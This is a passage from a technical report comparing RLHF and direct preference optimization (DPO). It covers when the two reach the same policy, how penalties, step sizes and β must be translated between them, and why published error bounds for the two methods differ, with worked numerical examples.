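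Developers can also leave out the reference policy. Liu and colleagues prove that preference optimization without a reference is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across responses. For a log-linear policy, leaving out the reference is the same as using a uniform one, which is always in the class at θ₀ = 0. In their experiments, the reference-free version did no better than DPO with a well-chosen β.

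### The theorems for general classes

Versions of the equivalence also hold for policies and rewards that aren't built from fixed features. Swamy and colleagues start with the case of no reference policy and β = 1. For each policy in a class Π, they define a reward equal to the policy's log-probability of the response, summed over its tokens, and they call the set of these rewards R(Π). By their Theorem 2.2, RLHF and direct maximum likelihood give the same policy if the reward class equals R(Π).

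The proof is the projection argument from earlier. If the best fit is unique, RLHF's reward is log π̂, where π̂ is the policy obtained by direct fitting. The target of the second stage is then exp(log π̂) = π̂, which is already in Π.

For linear rewards, the two classes can be equal only up to shifts that depend only on the prompt, because log-probabilities are never positive, while a linear class that contains a reward also contains its negative. The proof still works, since these shifts affect neither the fit nor the resulting policy.

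Theorem 2.3 adds a reference policy, still with β = 1. The reward class is still R(Π), but DPO's implicit rewards are now log π − log π_ref. Subtracting log π_ref can produce a different set from R(Π), so the two methods may no longer fit the same rewards. The theorem therefore also assumes that Π contains the policies that fit best among all policies, both with and without the reference. DPO's best fit is then proportional to π_ref times the best fit without a reference. This product is also the optimum for RLHF's second stage, and it is already in Π.

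Some extra assumption is necessary, as a small example shows. The feature (0, 1, 2) and the comparisons stay the same, but only policies with θ between −ln 2 and ln 2 are allowed. The reference is (4, 2, 1)/7, so θ₀ = −ln 2. The reward gaps between neighboring responses run from −ln 2 to ln 2 in R(Π), but from 0 to 2 ln 2 in DPO's implicit rewards. The gap that best fits the comparisons is ln 3. RLHF's reward model can only reach ln 2, so the resulting policy is uniform and gives C a probability of 33%. DPO can reach ln 3, and its policy, (4, 6, 9)/19, gives C 47%.

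If we remove the limits on θ, the problem disappears. Subtracting log π_ref shifts every parameter by θ₀, and shifting an infinite line along itself leaves it unchanged. The same is true with more features.

This is why log-linear policies don't need the extra assumption in Theorem 2.3. Suppose B beats A in 28 of 40 comparisons and C beats B in 32 of 40. The best-fitting policy of any kind would have unequal gaps, so it would not be log-linear. But the fuller answer wins 60 of 80 comparisons in total, so both routes fit a gap of ln 3 and reach the same policy.

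The assumption is also hard to satisfy with real data. The UltraFeedback dataset, which Liu and colleagues used, has 64,000 examples, each with one preferred and one rejected response. If a prompt has only one comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the rejected response's probability falls toward zero, so the set of all policies has no best-fitting member for Π to contain.

The equivalence result described earlier, Proposition 6 of Shi and colleagues, does not need this assumption because their implicit reward class already includes the reference. If that class equals the reward class and the best fit is unique, both methods choose the same reward, even if Π fits the data badly.

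For a general policy class, changing the reference policy can change the implicit reward class, so a reward class that matches under one reference may not match under another. But with unbounded log-linear policies, the same linear reward class matches under every reference that is log-linear in ψ.

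## What else must match: data, penalties, β and the optimizer

With shared features and a log-linear reference, the reward loss and the DPO loss are the same function under the substitution ω = β(θ − θ₀). Developers rarely minimize that function on its own. They add penalties, stop training early, choose a β for each method and sometimes collect new comparisons during training. Any of these choices can lead the two methods to different policies unless developers translate it from one set of coordinates to the other.

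### Penalties and norm limits

A ridge penalty keeps a model from fitting noise by adding λ‖ω‖² to the loss, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights. The change of variables turns it into

λ‖ω‖² = λβ²‖θ − θ₀‖².

The matching DPO penalty therefore has an extra factor of β², and it pulls the policy toward the reference policy. At β = 0.1, using the same λ for reward learning and DPO would make the DPO penalty a hundred times too strong.

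Ordinary weight decay pulls parameters toward zero instead, where a log-linear policy is uniform. The earlier two-question example, in which A answers neither question, B one and C both, shows the difference. With β = 0.5 and the reference policy (9, 3, 1)/13, the results are:

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, either route | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| RLHF with 0.06ω² | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
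| DPO with 0.015(θ − θ₀)² | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| DPO with 0.015θ² | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The penalty lowers the reward weight from ln 3 to about ln 2, and DPO matches this result exactly if its penalty is centered on θ₀. As the penalties grow, the policies in the second and third rows approach the reference policy, while the policy in the last row approaches the uniform policy.

Hard limits on the weights must be converted in the same way. Nika and colleagues require ‖ω‖ ≤ F for rewards and ‖θ‖ ≤ B for policies. The reward limit corresponds to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ F/β, a ball centered on the reference parameter θ₀, but their policy limit is a ball centered on zero. The two balls are the same only if θ₀ = 0 and B = F/β. They also require rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the reward model cannot give one response more than a 73% chance of being preferred over another. They put no such cap on DPO's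 implicit rewards.

Penalties also depend on how developers write the features. In the coffee-stain example, weights of (2, −0.55) on usable steps and length give the same rewards as weights of (1.45, −0.55) on useful words and filler words. Without a penalty, it makes no difference which pair of features each route uses. But the squared weights add up to 4.30 for the first pair and 2.41 for the second, so a ridge penalty is larger for the first even though the rewards are the same. Changing the unit of length from hundreds of words to words also divides its weight by 100 and its penalty by 10,000.

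If the features are related by φ = Mψ, the DPO penalty that matches λ‖ω‖² is λβ²‖(Mᵀ)⁻¹(θ − θ₀)‖². This reduces to λβ²‖θ − θ₀‖² when M only rotates or reflects the features.

### Step sizes and early stopping

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly subtracting its gradient times a step size. The DPO gradient is β times the reward gradient, so DPO with step size η computes

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − ηβ∇L_reward(β(θ_t − θ₀)).

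Let ω_t = β(θ_t − θ₀) be the reward weights implied by the policy after t steps. Subtracting θ₀ from both sides and multiplying by β gives

ω_(t+1) = ω_t − ηβ²∇L_reward(ω_t).

This is gradient descent on the reward loss with step size ηβ². DPO usually starts at θ₀, which corresponds to a reward model with all weights at zero. If the reward run starts with zero weights and uses this step size, the two routes imply the same policy after every step. Nika and colleagues scale their step sizes this way, with a reward step that does not depend on β and a DPO step of order 1/β². But they start both runs at random points, so the paths generally differ.

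If developers use the same step size for both methods, DPO learns more slowly whenever β is below 1. In the two-question example with β = 0.5 and a uniform reference, ten reward-learning steps of size 1 bring the reward weight to 0.99, close to its final value of 1.10, while ten DPO steps of the same size bring the implied weight to only 0.48. Stopping after ten steps gives C a probability of 86% under RLHF and 65% under DPO, although both would reach 89% if training continued. With a DPO step size of 4, the gap disappears.

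Developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. If both methods stop after the same number of steps, they will have fit the data to different degrees. It is safer to stop when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest, because that loss is also the same function in both coordinates.

The factor of β² applies only to plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels one factor of β, so the matching reward step size is about ηβ. Changing the feature basis also changes the path of gradient descent, but not the unpenalized minimum.

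RLHF can also stop early in its second stage. Natural gradient steps correct for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. When the reward and policy share features, these steps move θ in a straight line from θ₀ toward θ₀ + ω̂/β, so stopping halfway gives the policy that would be optimal if β were twice as large.

### Comparisons that leave the fit undetermined

Every example so far has had a unique best fit. That changes if people compare only two of the coffee-stain responses, A and B, and pick A 75% of the time. Both give usable steps, so their features differ only in length. The best weight on length is −0.55, but any weight on usable steps fits equally well.

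Nika and colleagues summarize a dataset by a covariance matrix, which averages the products of the feature differences. Here that matrix is singular, so the weights can move in some direction without changing the loss or the reward difference between any two compared responses. This does no harm if the rewards change only by a shift that depends only on the prompt, but here weights with the same loss give different rewards to C, the response that recommends buying a new shirt.

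With β = 1 and the earlier reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a weight of 2 on usable steps gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10. A weight of 0 gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. Both policies fit the comparisons equally well.

RLHF and DPO have the same set of tied policies, but the training procedure determines which one each method returns. Gradient descent from θ₀, or from zero reward weights, never changes the weight on usable steps, so it ends at the second policy. Any small ridge penalty centered on θ₀ gives the same result. Weight decay toward zero would instead make A and C equally likely, even though the reference policy gives them different probabilities.

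### When one direction explains every label

Logistic regression has no finite minimizer when the labels are too consistent. If people always prefer the fuller answer, the loss in the two-question example is −log σ(ω), which falls toward zero as ω grows but never reaches it. With more features, the same happens whenever the data are separable, meaning that some set of weights gives the winner a higher reward in every comparison.

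Separable data are easy to produce by accident. If the comparisons' feature differences are linearly independent, some weights will fit every label, even if the labels are random. A reward model with 2,048 features can therefore separate up to 2,048 such comparisons.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) study how the KL penalty behaves when one response always wins. The Bradley–Terry model then needs an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability however large β is. They point out that this can happen even when the preferred response would win only 80% of the time, because a few labels may all agree by chance. With three labels, it wins all of them about half the time.

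They then argue that RLHF may resist this problem better than DPO. In practice, developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and the policy closer to the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model.

The argument compares RLHF with a regularized reward against DPO with no matching penalty. With shared features, the protection comes from the penalty, which DPO can also use. In an example where the fuller answer wins every comparison between neighbors and the reference is uniform, the penalty 0.06ω² keeps the reward weight at about 1.51, so the policy gives C a probability of 79% at β = 1 and 44% at β = 5. DPO with the penalty 0.06β²(θ − θ₀)² gives the same policies. Without a penalty, both methods push C toward 100% at every β.

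Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whenever the reward loss has a minimizer, even if the preferences do not follow a Bradley–Terry model. Their experiments compare DPO with a new method, identity preference optimization (IPO), and do not include RLHF. In one experiment, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three responses, and the labels ranked the responses consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

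IPO avoids infinite rewards by changing the loss. In this report's notation, it minimizes the average of

(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − ½)²,

up to a constant factor. Each comparison pulls the implicit reward gap toward ½ and no further. For two responses, a uniform reference and a winner that never loses, the winner's probability is σ(1/(2β)), or 62% at β = 1.

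With shared features, the change of variables also works for the IPO loss. If a two-stage method fit a linear reward by least squares, with a target reward gap of ½ for every comparison, and then optimized the policy as usual, it would return the IPO policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) accordingly describes IPO as a response to overfitting in both DPO and RLHF.

### Changing β after training

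The two routes also need the same β. The fitted reward weights ω̂ do not depend on β, but the distance from the reference, θ̂ − θ₀ = ω̂/β, does. If RLHF uses β = 0.5 and DPO uses β = 0.1, DPO moves the parameters five times as far from the reference as RLHF does.

Developers can correct this without training again. To convert a log-linear DPO policy from β to a new value β′, they compute

θ′ = θ₀ + (β/β′)(θ̂ − θ₀).

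In the two-question example with the reference (9, 3, 1)/13, training at β = 0.5 gives θ̂ = ln 3. Rescaling this one policy produces the others:

| New β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 (as trained) | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The same rule works directly on probabilities:

π′(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − β/β′) · π̂(y|x)^(β/β′).

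The normalization must be over whole responses, because mixing the two sets of probabilities one token at a time would generally produce a different distribution.

Rescaling gives the same policy as retraining only if retraining would recover the same ω̂. That holds for an unpenalized fit that has converged. It fails if developers keep a fixed penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖², because a smaller β then penalizes the reward more strongly. It also fails if they stop training after a fixed number of steps, because β changes how fast DPO learns.

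### New comparisons during training

The equivalence assumes that DPO and reward learning fit the same comparisons. Online DPO breaks this assumption by collecting more comparisons during training. The current policy generates responses, people or a scoring model compare them, and training continues on the results.

If the shared reward class contains the true reward, new comparisons make the estimate more precise but do not change its target. If the class is misspecified, no reward in it fits every pair, and the best fit depends on which pairs appear most often. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can then outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO, even though those two perform equally well.

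The example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards of 24, 12 and 0. The third response's features lie halfway between those of the other two, so every linear reward places it halfway between them. Any linear reward that ranks the first response above the second therefore also ranks the third above the second, even though the third's true reward is lower. The reference policy is uniform, β is 1, and the policy class limits the implicit reward gap between the first two responses to 4 in either direction.

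Ordinary DPO trains on all three pairs equally often. The two pairs that include the first response push the gap up, while the pair with the second and third responses pushes it down. These effects balance at a gap of about 1.5, which gives the first response a probability of 59%.

As online DPO makes the first response more likely, it samples the troublesome pair less often. That pair's share of comparisons between different responses falls from a third to under 2%, and the gap rises to its limit of 4. The first response then has a probability of 87%, and the regularized value rises from 15.6 to 20.3.

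Online DPO's improvement comes from the new comparisons, so RLHF could improve in the same way. Refitting the reward to the comparisons online DPO collected would give the same best fit. RLHF could also reach the same point by repeatedly collecting comparisons from the current policy and refitting the reward.

Online DPO and RLHF can take different training paths even when they have the same target policy. Shi and colleagues analyze PILAF, a sampling scheme that draws some pairs from the current policy and others from two versions of it, one further from the reference policy and one closer to it. With PILAF, online DPO's gradient approximates the gradient of RLHF's second stage, but the possible error grows with the scale of the rewards. When they trained GPT-2 Large with rewards multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF gained a clear advantage as the scale increased.

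### The claim that the equivalence is conditional

The condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem is that the reference log-odds of each preferred response exceed −Δr*/β, where Δr* is the response's true reward advantage. The earlier counterexample violated this condition, yet both routes still returned the same policy. The proof's mistake is in how it treats the labels.

Yang and colleagues' proof starts at the RLHF optimum and slightly raises the probability of a preferred response. This lowers the DPO loss on the comparisons that response won, so they conclude that DPO's minimum lies elsewhere. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferred response also loses some comparisons, and the loss on those goes up.

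In the two-question example, B beats A in 30 of 40 comparisons. At the fitted gap of ln 3, the 30 wins push the gap up with a total force of 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, and the 10 losses push it down with a total force of 10 × 0.75 = 7.5, so the gap doesn't move. This part of the proof also never uses the fact that the condition is violated, so the same calculation would rule out equivalence even when the condition holds. That contradicts the other half of the theorem.

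The argument holds if the preferred response wins every recorded comparison and the policy is flexible enough to fit them all. DPO then widens the gap without limit. But those data are separable, so RLHF's reward model would also widen its reward gap without limit. Yang and colleagues get a finite RLHF optimum because they give RLHF the true reward, while DPO learns from the labels.

Their condition instead determines whether the optimal policy ranks two responses as people do. If the reference log-odds are below −Δr*/β, the RLHF optimum itself favors the rejected response, as it did in the counterexample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, and also that DPO's algebra holds either way. Without the condition, neither method guarantees that the policy agrees with people's preferences.

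They found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term Δr*/β averaged only 0.20, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs in which the reference policy already gave the rejected response a higher probability. It does not measure how often RLHF and DPO disagree. An average Δr*/β of 0.20 implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a preference of about 50.5%, which suggests that the reward scores were not on that model's scale.

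Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that favors the preferred response in each pair. In the training loss, this becomes a margin subtracted from the implicit reward gap:

−E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − m)], with m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

γ sets the strength of the correction, which is larger for responses to which the reference assigns low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational answers, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues first damaged the reference by training it on rejected responses. Across three levels of damage, CPO scored 24–28% and DPO 15–17%.

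These results suggest that a margin can help when the reference policy is poor. They do not show that DPO and RLHF differ, because none of the experiments trained a policy with two-stage RLHF. If the reward and policy share features, developers could subtract the same margin when fitting the reward, and RLHF would then return the CPO policy.

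## Why published error bounds differ for the same policy

A policy trained on a limited number of comparisons falls short of the best one. For n comparisons, d_R reward features and d_P policy features, Nika and colleagues bound this shortfall at order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. They infer that when d_R = d_P, RLHF does better with few comparisons and DPO with many.

If DPO and reward learning use the same features, they return the same policy at every sample size n, so neither can outperform the other. Their published bounds differ because the two proofs use different arguments to turn an error in the fitted weights into lost value, although either argument works for both methods.

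### The two theorems

Both theorems assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is linear in φ and lies between 0 and 1, and that an optimizer solves each training problem exactly. The theorems bound the raw gap, which is the highest possible expected reward minus the trained policy's expected reward. Nika and colleagues split this gap into the regularized gap, which is the shortfall in regularized value, and a remainder D, which comes from the KL penalty.

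For RLHF, Theorem 4.1 puts the raw gap at D plus a term of order

Λ_R·√((d_R + log(6/δ))/(S_R²n) + λF²),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage factor Λ_R is large when some combination of reward features barely varies between the compared responses. F is the limit on the reward weights and λ is a small positive constant. S_R is the slope of the logistic function at 2F, which is small if one response can win almost every time, because each label then carries little information.

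For DPO, Theorem 4.2 also assumes that the reference policy is log-linear in ψ and that ψ can express every reward that φ can. It needs n to be at least of order tr(Σ_P†)/(βB²), where Σ_P† is the pseudo-inverse of the policy features' covariance matrix and B is the limit on the policy parameters. The raw gap is then D plus a term of order

Λ_P(d_P + 1)/(βn) + βλΛ_P·B².

With coverage and norm limits held fixed and λ small, these terms reduce to √(d_R/n) and d_P/(βn).

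If φ = ψ, with d features, and the norm limits match, then the policies are identical, so they have the same raw gap, regularized gap and D. Nika and colleagues write both terms with the symbol Θ, which means that the error is of exactly that order, up to constants. Because the two terms have different orders, they cannot both be correct for the same gap, although two different upper bounds could be.

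### The linear argument

Write J for the regularized value under the true reward and Ĵ for the regularized value under the fitted reward. Let π* and π̂ be the policies that maximize them. The regularized gap is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. In the other two brackets the KL penalties cancel and leave only differences in reward. If m* and m̂ are the average features of responses drawn from π* and π̂, then

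regularized gap ≤ (ω* − ω̂)ᵀ(m* − m̂).

Feature vectors have length at most 1, so m* − m̂ has length at most 2. Zhu and colleagues show that the weight error ω* − ω̂ is of order √(d/n) in the directions the comparisons cover. Multiplying these two bounds gives a bound of order √(d/n).

The proof of Theorem 4.1 adds another term of order 1/√n because RLHF's second stage optimizes the policy only on prompts in the dataset. This term is unnecessary when the reward and policy share features, because the policy with parameter θ₀ + ω̂/β is then optimal for the fitted reward on every prompt.

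### The quadratic argument

The derivation of the optimal policy showed that maximizing the regularized value is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Multiplying by −β recovers the value itself, β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest at π = π*. Therefore

regularized gap of π = β·KL(π ‖ π*),

averaged over prompts. This is an equality, and it holds for any policy, however developers trained it.

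KL divergence is zero at π = π* and cannot be negative, so it is flat there and grows with the square of a small error. For log-linear policies,

KL(π_θ̂ ‖ π_θ*) ≈ ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀC(θ̂ − θ*),

where C is the covariance matrix of the features of responses drawn from the policy. Since θ̂ − θ* = (ω̂ − ω*)/β, the gap becomes

regularized gap ≈ (1/(2β))·(ω̂ − ω*)ᵀC(ω̂ − ω*).

Because the features have length at most 1, the gap is at most ‖ω̂ − ω*‖²/(2β), even when the weight error is large. The squared weight error is of order d/n, so this bound is of order d/(βn).

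Nika and colleagues use the linear argument for RLHF and the quadratic one for DPO, but each argument applies to both methods. The last formula contains only reward weights, so it also applies to a policy obtained from a reward model. The linear argument applies to any policy that is optimal for its fitted reward, and a DPO policy is optimal for its implicit reward.

The two arguments give similar bounds until the last step of the linear one. The linear argument drops the middle bracket, which equals −β·KL(π* ‖ π̂). This leaves the product (ω* − ω̂)ᵀ(m* − m̂), which equals β·KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + β·KL(π* ‖ π̂), or about twice the true gap when errors are small. The last step then loses accuracy by replacing m* − m̂ with a constant, even though this difference shrinks as the weights converge.

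The two-question example shows how much this matters. Take β = 0.5, a uniform reference and a true weight of ln 3. If the fuller answer happens to win 28 of 40 comparisons in each pair, the fitted weight is too low by 0.25:

| Quantity | Error of 0.25 | Error of 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Regularized gap | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Product of weight error and feature difference | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Same product, with the largest possible feature difference | 0.50 | 0.25 |

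Halving the error halves the last row but cuts the true gap by a factor of almost five.

### Where the bounds cross

Both bounds hold, so the smaller one is the better guarantee. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, they are:

| β | Linear bound, √(d/n) | Quadratic bound, d/(βn) | Better guarantee for either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

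In each row, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. A reader who took the second column for RLHF and the third for DPO would wrongly conclude that RLHF is ten times better at β = 0.01 and ten times worse at β = 1.

The quadratic bound is the linear bound squared and divided by β, so the two are equal when β = √(d/n), or equivalently n = d/β². With d = 100, that is 100 comparisons at β = 1 and 10,000 at β = 0.1.

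Nika and colleagues put the dividing line near n = d and suggest that RLHF has the smaller gap when n < d, which they consider usual for language models. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, and √(d/n) exceeds 1 when n < d. If β is at most 1, the quadratic bound also exceeds 1, so neither bound guarantees anything.

They also argue that RLHF can set β to zero but DPO cannot, because d/(βn) grows without limit. The linear bound shows that DPO's error does not have to grow this way. DPO's loss does become constant at β = 0, but developers can train at another β and rescale the policy. As β shrinks, both methods approach the greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest fitted reward. Both would therefore share its losses when the comparisons cover some responses poorly. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses where this happens and the greedy policy loses at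 least 0.1 in expected reward on average, for every n above 1.

### What the lower bounds establish

A Θ claim also needs a lower bound. For RLHF, Nika and colleagues take theirs from Zhu and colleagues, who prove that for any learning method there is some problem on which the raw gap is at least of order Λ√(d/n). This worst-case bound covers every method that learns from the comparisons, including DPO. It concerns expected reward without a KL penalty, so it does not give a lower bound on the regularized gap.

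The bounds also use different coverage measures. Zhu and colleagues' Λ describes how well the comparisons cover the features of the optimal policy's responses, while Λ_R depends on the worst-covered direction. Limiting Λ_R therefore allows fewer problems than limiting Λ and may exclude the hardest ones.

To carry the result over, Nika and colleagues set the reference policy equal to the policy with the highest expected reward. The construction then fails, because that policy puts all its probability on the best responses and RLHF can only reweight the reference's probabilities. RLHF would therefore return a policy with no raw gap, whatever the labels were.

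The lower bound for DPO does concern the regularized gap. It uses policy features that span every direction and average to zero, so the gap is at least βκ/2 times the squared parameter error for some κ > 0. But κ depends on the smallest probability that the policy gives any response. If two responses have rewards 1 apart and the reference is uniform, the worse one has a probability of 27% at β = 1 and about 0.005% at β = 0.1. κ therefore changes with β and cannot be treated as a constant inside Θ. The linear bound confirms this, since an error of order d/(βn) would exceed that bound whenever β is well below √(d/n).

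The bound on the parameter error comes from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015). For items with one quality score each, no score larger than a fixed limit, they prove that the worst-case squared error is of order σ²d/n, where σ is the noise level that divides the score difference inside the logistic function. DPO multiplies this difference by β instead, so σ = 1/β and the squared error is of order d/(β²n).

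Nika and colleagues quote the bound on the KL divergence as d/(βn). Multiplying that by the β in front of the KL divergence would give d/n, but they write the result as d/(βn), which is the correct rate. Their upper bound should also contain Λ_P² rather than Λ_P. With coverage included, the bounds cross at β = Λ√(d/n).

The two lower bounds use different problems, different limits on the weights and different measures of value. Neither bound gives an example of a problem where one route loses more than the other.

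### Fast rates for reward learning

Other researchers have since proved the quadratic rate for methods that fit a reward first. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents both arguments. Earlier analyses of RLHF used the linear argument and needed on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to reduce the regularized gap to ε. The paper shows that the gap is at most 1/β times the variance of the reward error, taken under a policy that is optimal for a reward between the true and the fitted one. With this bound, order 1/(βε) comparisons are enough for small ε.

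Their method follows two-stage RLHF but also collects a second batch of comparisons from an intermediate policy and refits the reward. For a fixed dataset, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reaches the 1/ε rate even if the data cover only the responses that the optimal policy favors. It does this by lowering the estimated reward wherever data are sparse, and it extends the result to pairwise comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) treats this rate as established, and *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) seeks fast rates for Q-learning, a method for sequences of decisions.

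Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound for preference data. For β below ¼ and ε below 1/256, every algorithm has some problem on which it needs at least the smaller of d/(βε) and d/ε² comparisons, up to constants. Their formula has the logarithm of the number of distinguishable rewards in place of d. Solving for the error gives the smaller of d/(βn) and √(d/n), which is the last column of the table. The bound applies equally to both routes, but it does not determine how the error depends on Λ, because the hard problems can have very poor coverage.

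These proofs require bounded rewards, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues argue that DPO has no equivalent of clipping a reward model. But when the policy and reward model share features, the corresponding limit on ‖θ − θ₀‖ bounds DPO's implicit reward.

The fast rate applies only to the regularized gap. Zhao, Ji and colleagues point out that learning to maximize the raw reward still takes at least on the order of 1/ε² samples. This is because a large penalty weight β reduces the estimation error but can keep the policy far from the highest-reward one, and the resulting loss of reward can grow in proportion to β. Balancing that loss against the estimation error, d/(βn), gives β of order √(d/n) and a total error of the same order. Nika and colleagues recommend this β for DPO, and with it their two bounds agree again.

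### Which comparisons need different features

With shared features, none of the paper's rankings by sample size or β holds. Ignoring constants, Nika and colleagues' bounds shrink by a factor of 1 − 1/n per step for reward learning and 1 − β/n for DPO, so DPO appears to train more slowly when β is below 1. With shared features, this difference also disappears once the step sizes and starting points match.

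The claim that DPO does better when the true reward is not linear in φ holds only if the policy features can express what the reward features cannot. Shi and colleagues find a separate advantage for RLHF when few features affect the reward, which depends on using that sparsity to fit the reward.

The comparison by number of features still partly holds when φ and ψ differ. Suppose ψ can express every reward that φ can, and more. RLHF then estimates d_R weights and DPO estimates d_P, and both arguments apply to each method with its own number of weights. With d_R = 100, d_P = 400 and n = 10,000, the smaller of the two error bounds at β = 1 is 0.01 for RLHF and 0.04 for DPO. At β = 0.01, it is 0.1 for RLHF and 0.2 for DPO.

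RLHF has the better guarantee at both settings, so the ranking no longer reverses as β changes. But these are upper bounds, so DPO may still do better on a particular dataset. The difference disappears if the 300 extra policy features produce no new rewards.

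## When the policy features cannot express the reward

Suppose that RLHF's first stage learns the true reward exactly, but the optimal policy for this reward, π*, lies outside the policy class. RLHF can then only find the best policy within the class. DPO chooses from the same class by a different criterion, so it usually finds a different policy.

RLHF can't do worse than DPO here, because its second stage maximizes the regularized value over the whole policy class, which includes DPO's policy. Shi and colleagues use this argument in their Proposition 3, and then show that RLHF can do strictly better. The size of the gap depends on how badly the policy features fit the reward, on β, and on which responses people compared.

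### Two projections

Both methods select the policy in the class closest to a target, but they measure distance differently. The regularized value of a policy is a constant minus β·KL(π ‖ π*), so RLHF returns the policy in the class that minimizes KL(π ‖ π*).

DPO works with rewards instead. In their Proposition 1, Gopalan and colleagues show that, with labels averaged over the true preferences, DPO picks the reward r in its implicit reward class that minimizes

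Σ n(x,y,y′)·KL(p*(x,y,y′) ‖ p_r(x,y,y′)).

The sum runs over pairs of responses. For each pair, n is the number of times people compared it, p* is the true probability that y beats y′, and p_r is the probability that the reward r predicts. Each KL divergence is between the Bernoulli distributions with probabilities p* and p_r. The proof is that the expected logistic loss on any pair equals this KL divergence plus the entropy of the true label, which does not depend on the policy.

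If the implicit reward class contains the true reward, every term can reach zero at once, so the counts don't matter. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair can mean a worse fit on another, and the counts determine which pairs the policy fits more closely.

The gradients make the difference between the two methods easier to see. Take a log-linear policy and a single prompt. Write Δψ for the difference in features between two responses, Δr* for the difference in true reward, and Δr̂ for the difference in implicit reward. For RLHF, the gradient of the regularized value is

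Σ π_θ(y)π_θ(y′)·Δψ·(Δr* − Δr̂),

which follows from a calculation by Shi and colleagues. For DPO, the direction that lowers the loss is proportional to

Σ n(y,y′)·Δψ·(σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂)).

Both sums run over pairs of responses and move the implicit reward difference toward the true one. RLHF weights a pair by how often the current policy would produce those two responses, while DPO weights it by how often the pair appears in the dataset. RLHF also responds to errors in the reward itself, whereas DPO responds to errors in the predicted win rate, which hardly changes once one response wins nearly every time.

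### The running example with a coarser policy

In the two-question example, the reward feature is still the number of questions each response answers, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Suppose the policy feature is now only whether a response answers any question, so it is 0 for A and 1 for both B and C. Every log-linear policy with this feature gives B and C the same probability.

The comparisons are the same as before, with β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, so the reward model again fits rewards of 0, ln 3 and 2 ln 3. We now take these to be the true rewards.

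RLHF and DPO produce different policies here, as they did with the policy feature (0, 0, 1). RLHF uses the average reward of B and C, which is 1.5 ln 3. Dividing it by β gives θ = ln 27 and the policy (1, 27, 27)/55. DPO learns only from the comparisons between A and B, which give θ = ln 9 and the policy (1, 9, 9)/19.

| Method | A | B | C | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, searching all policies | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.706 |
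| RLHF, searching the restricted class | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.454 |
| DPO in the restricted class | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.443 |

The restricted class accounts for most of the loss, 0.252 under both methods. DPO loses another 0.011 because it can't use people's comparisons of B and C. The reward model can use these comparisons, which show that C is better than B and so raise the average reward of responses that answer something.

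The policy DPO learns also depends on which pairs people compared, even with unlimited labels for each pair. Under the true rewards, C would beat A 90% of the time. The table below shows how many times more likely DPO makes B or C than A for different datasets. Comparisons between B and C don't affect the result.

| Comparisons that involve A | DPO's ratio of B (or C) to A | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|
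| A with B only | 9 | 1.443 |
| A with B and A with C, equally often | 22 | 1.454 |
| A with C only | 81 | 1.452 |

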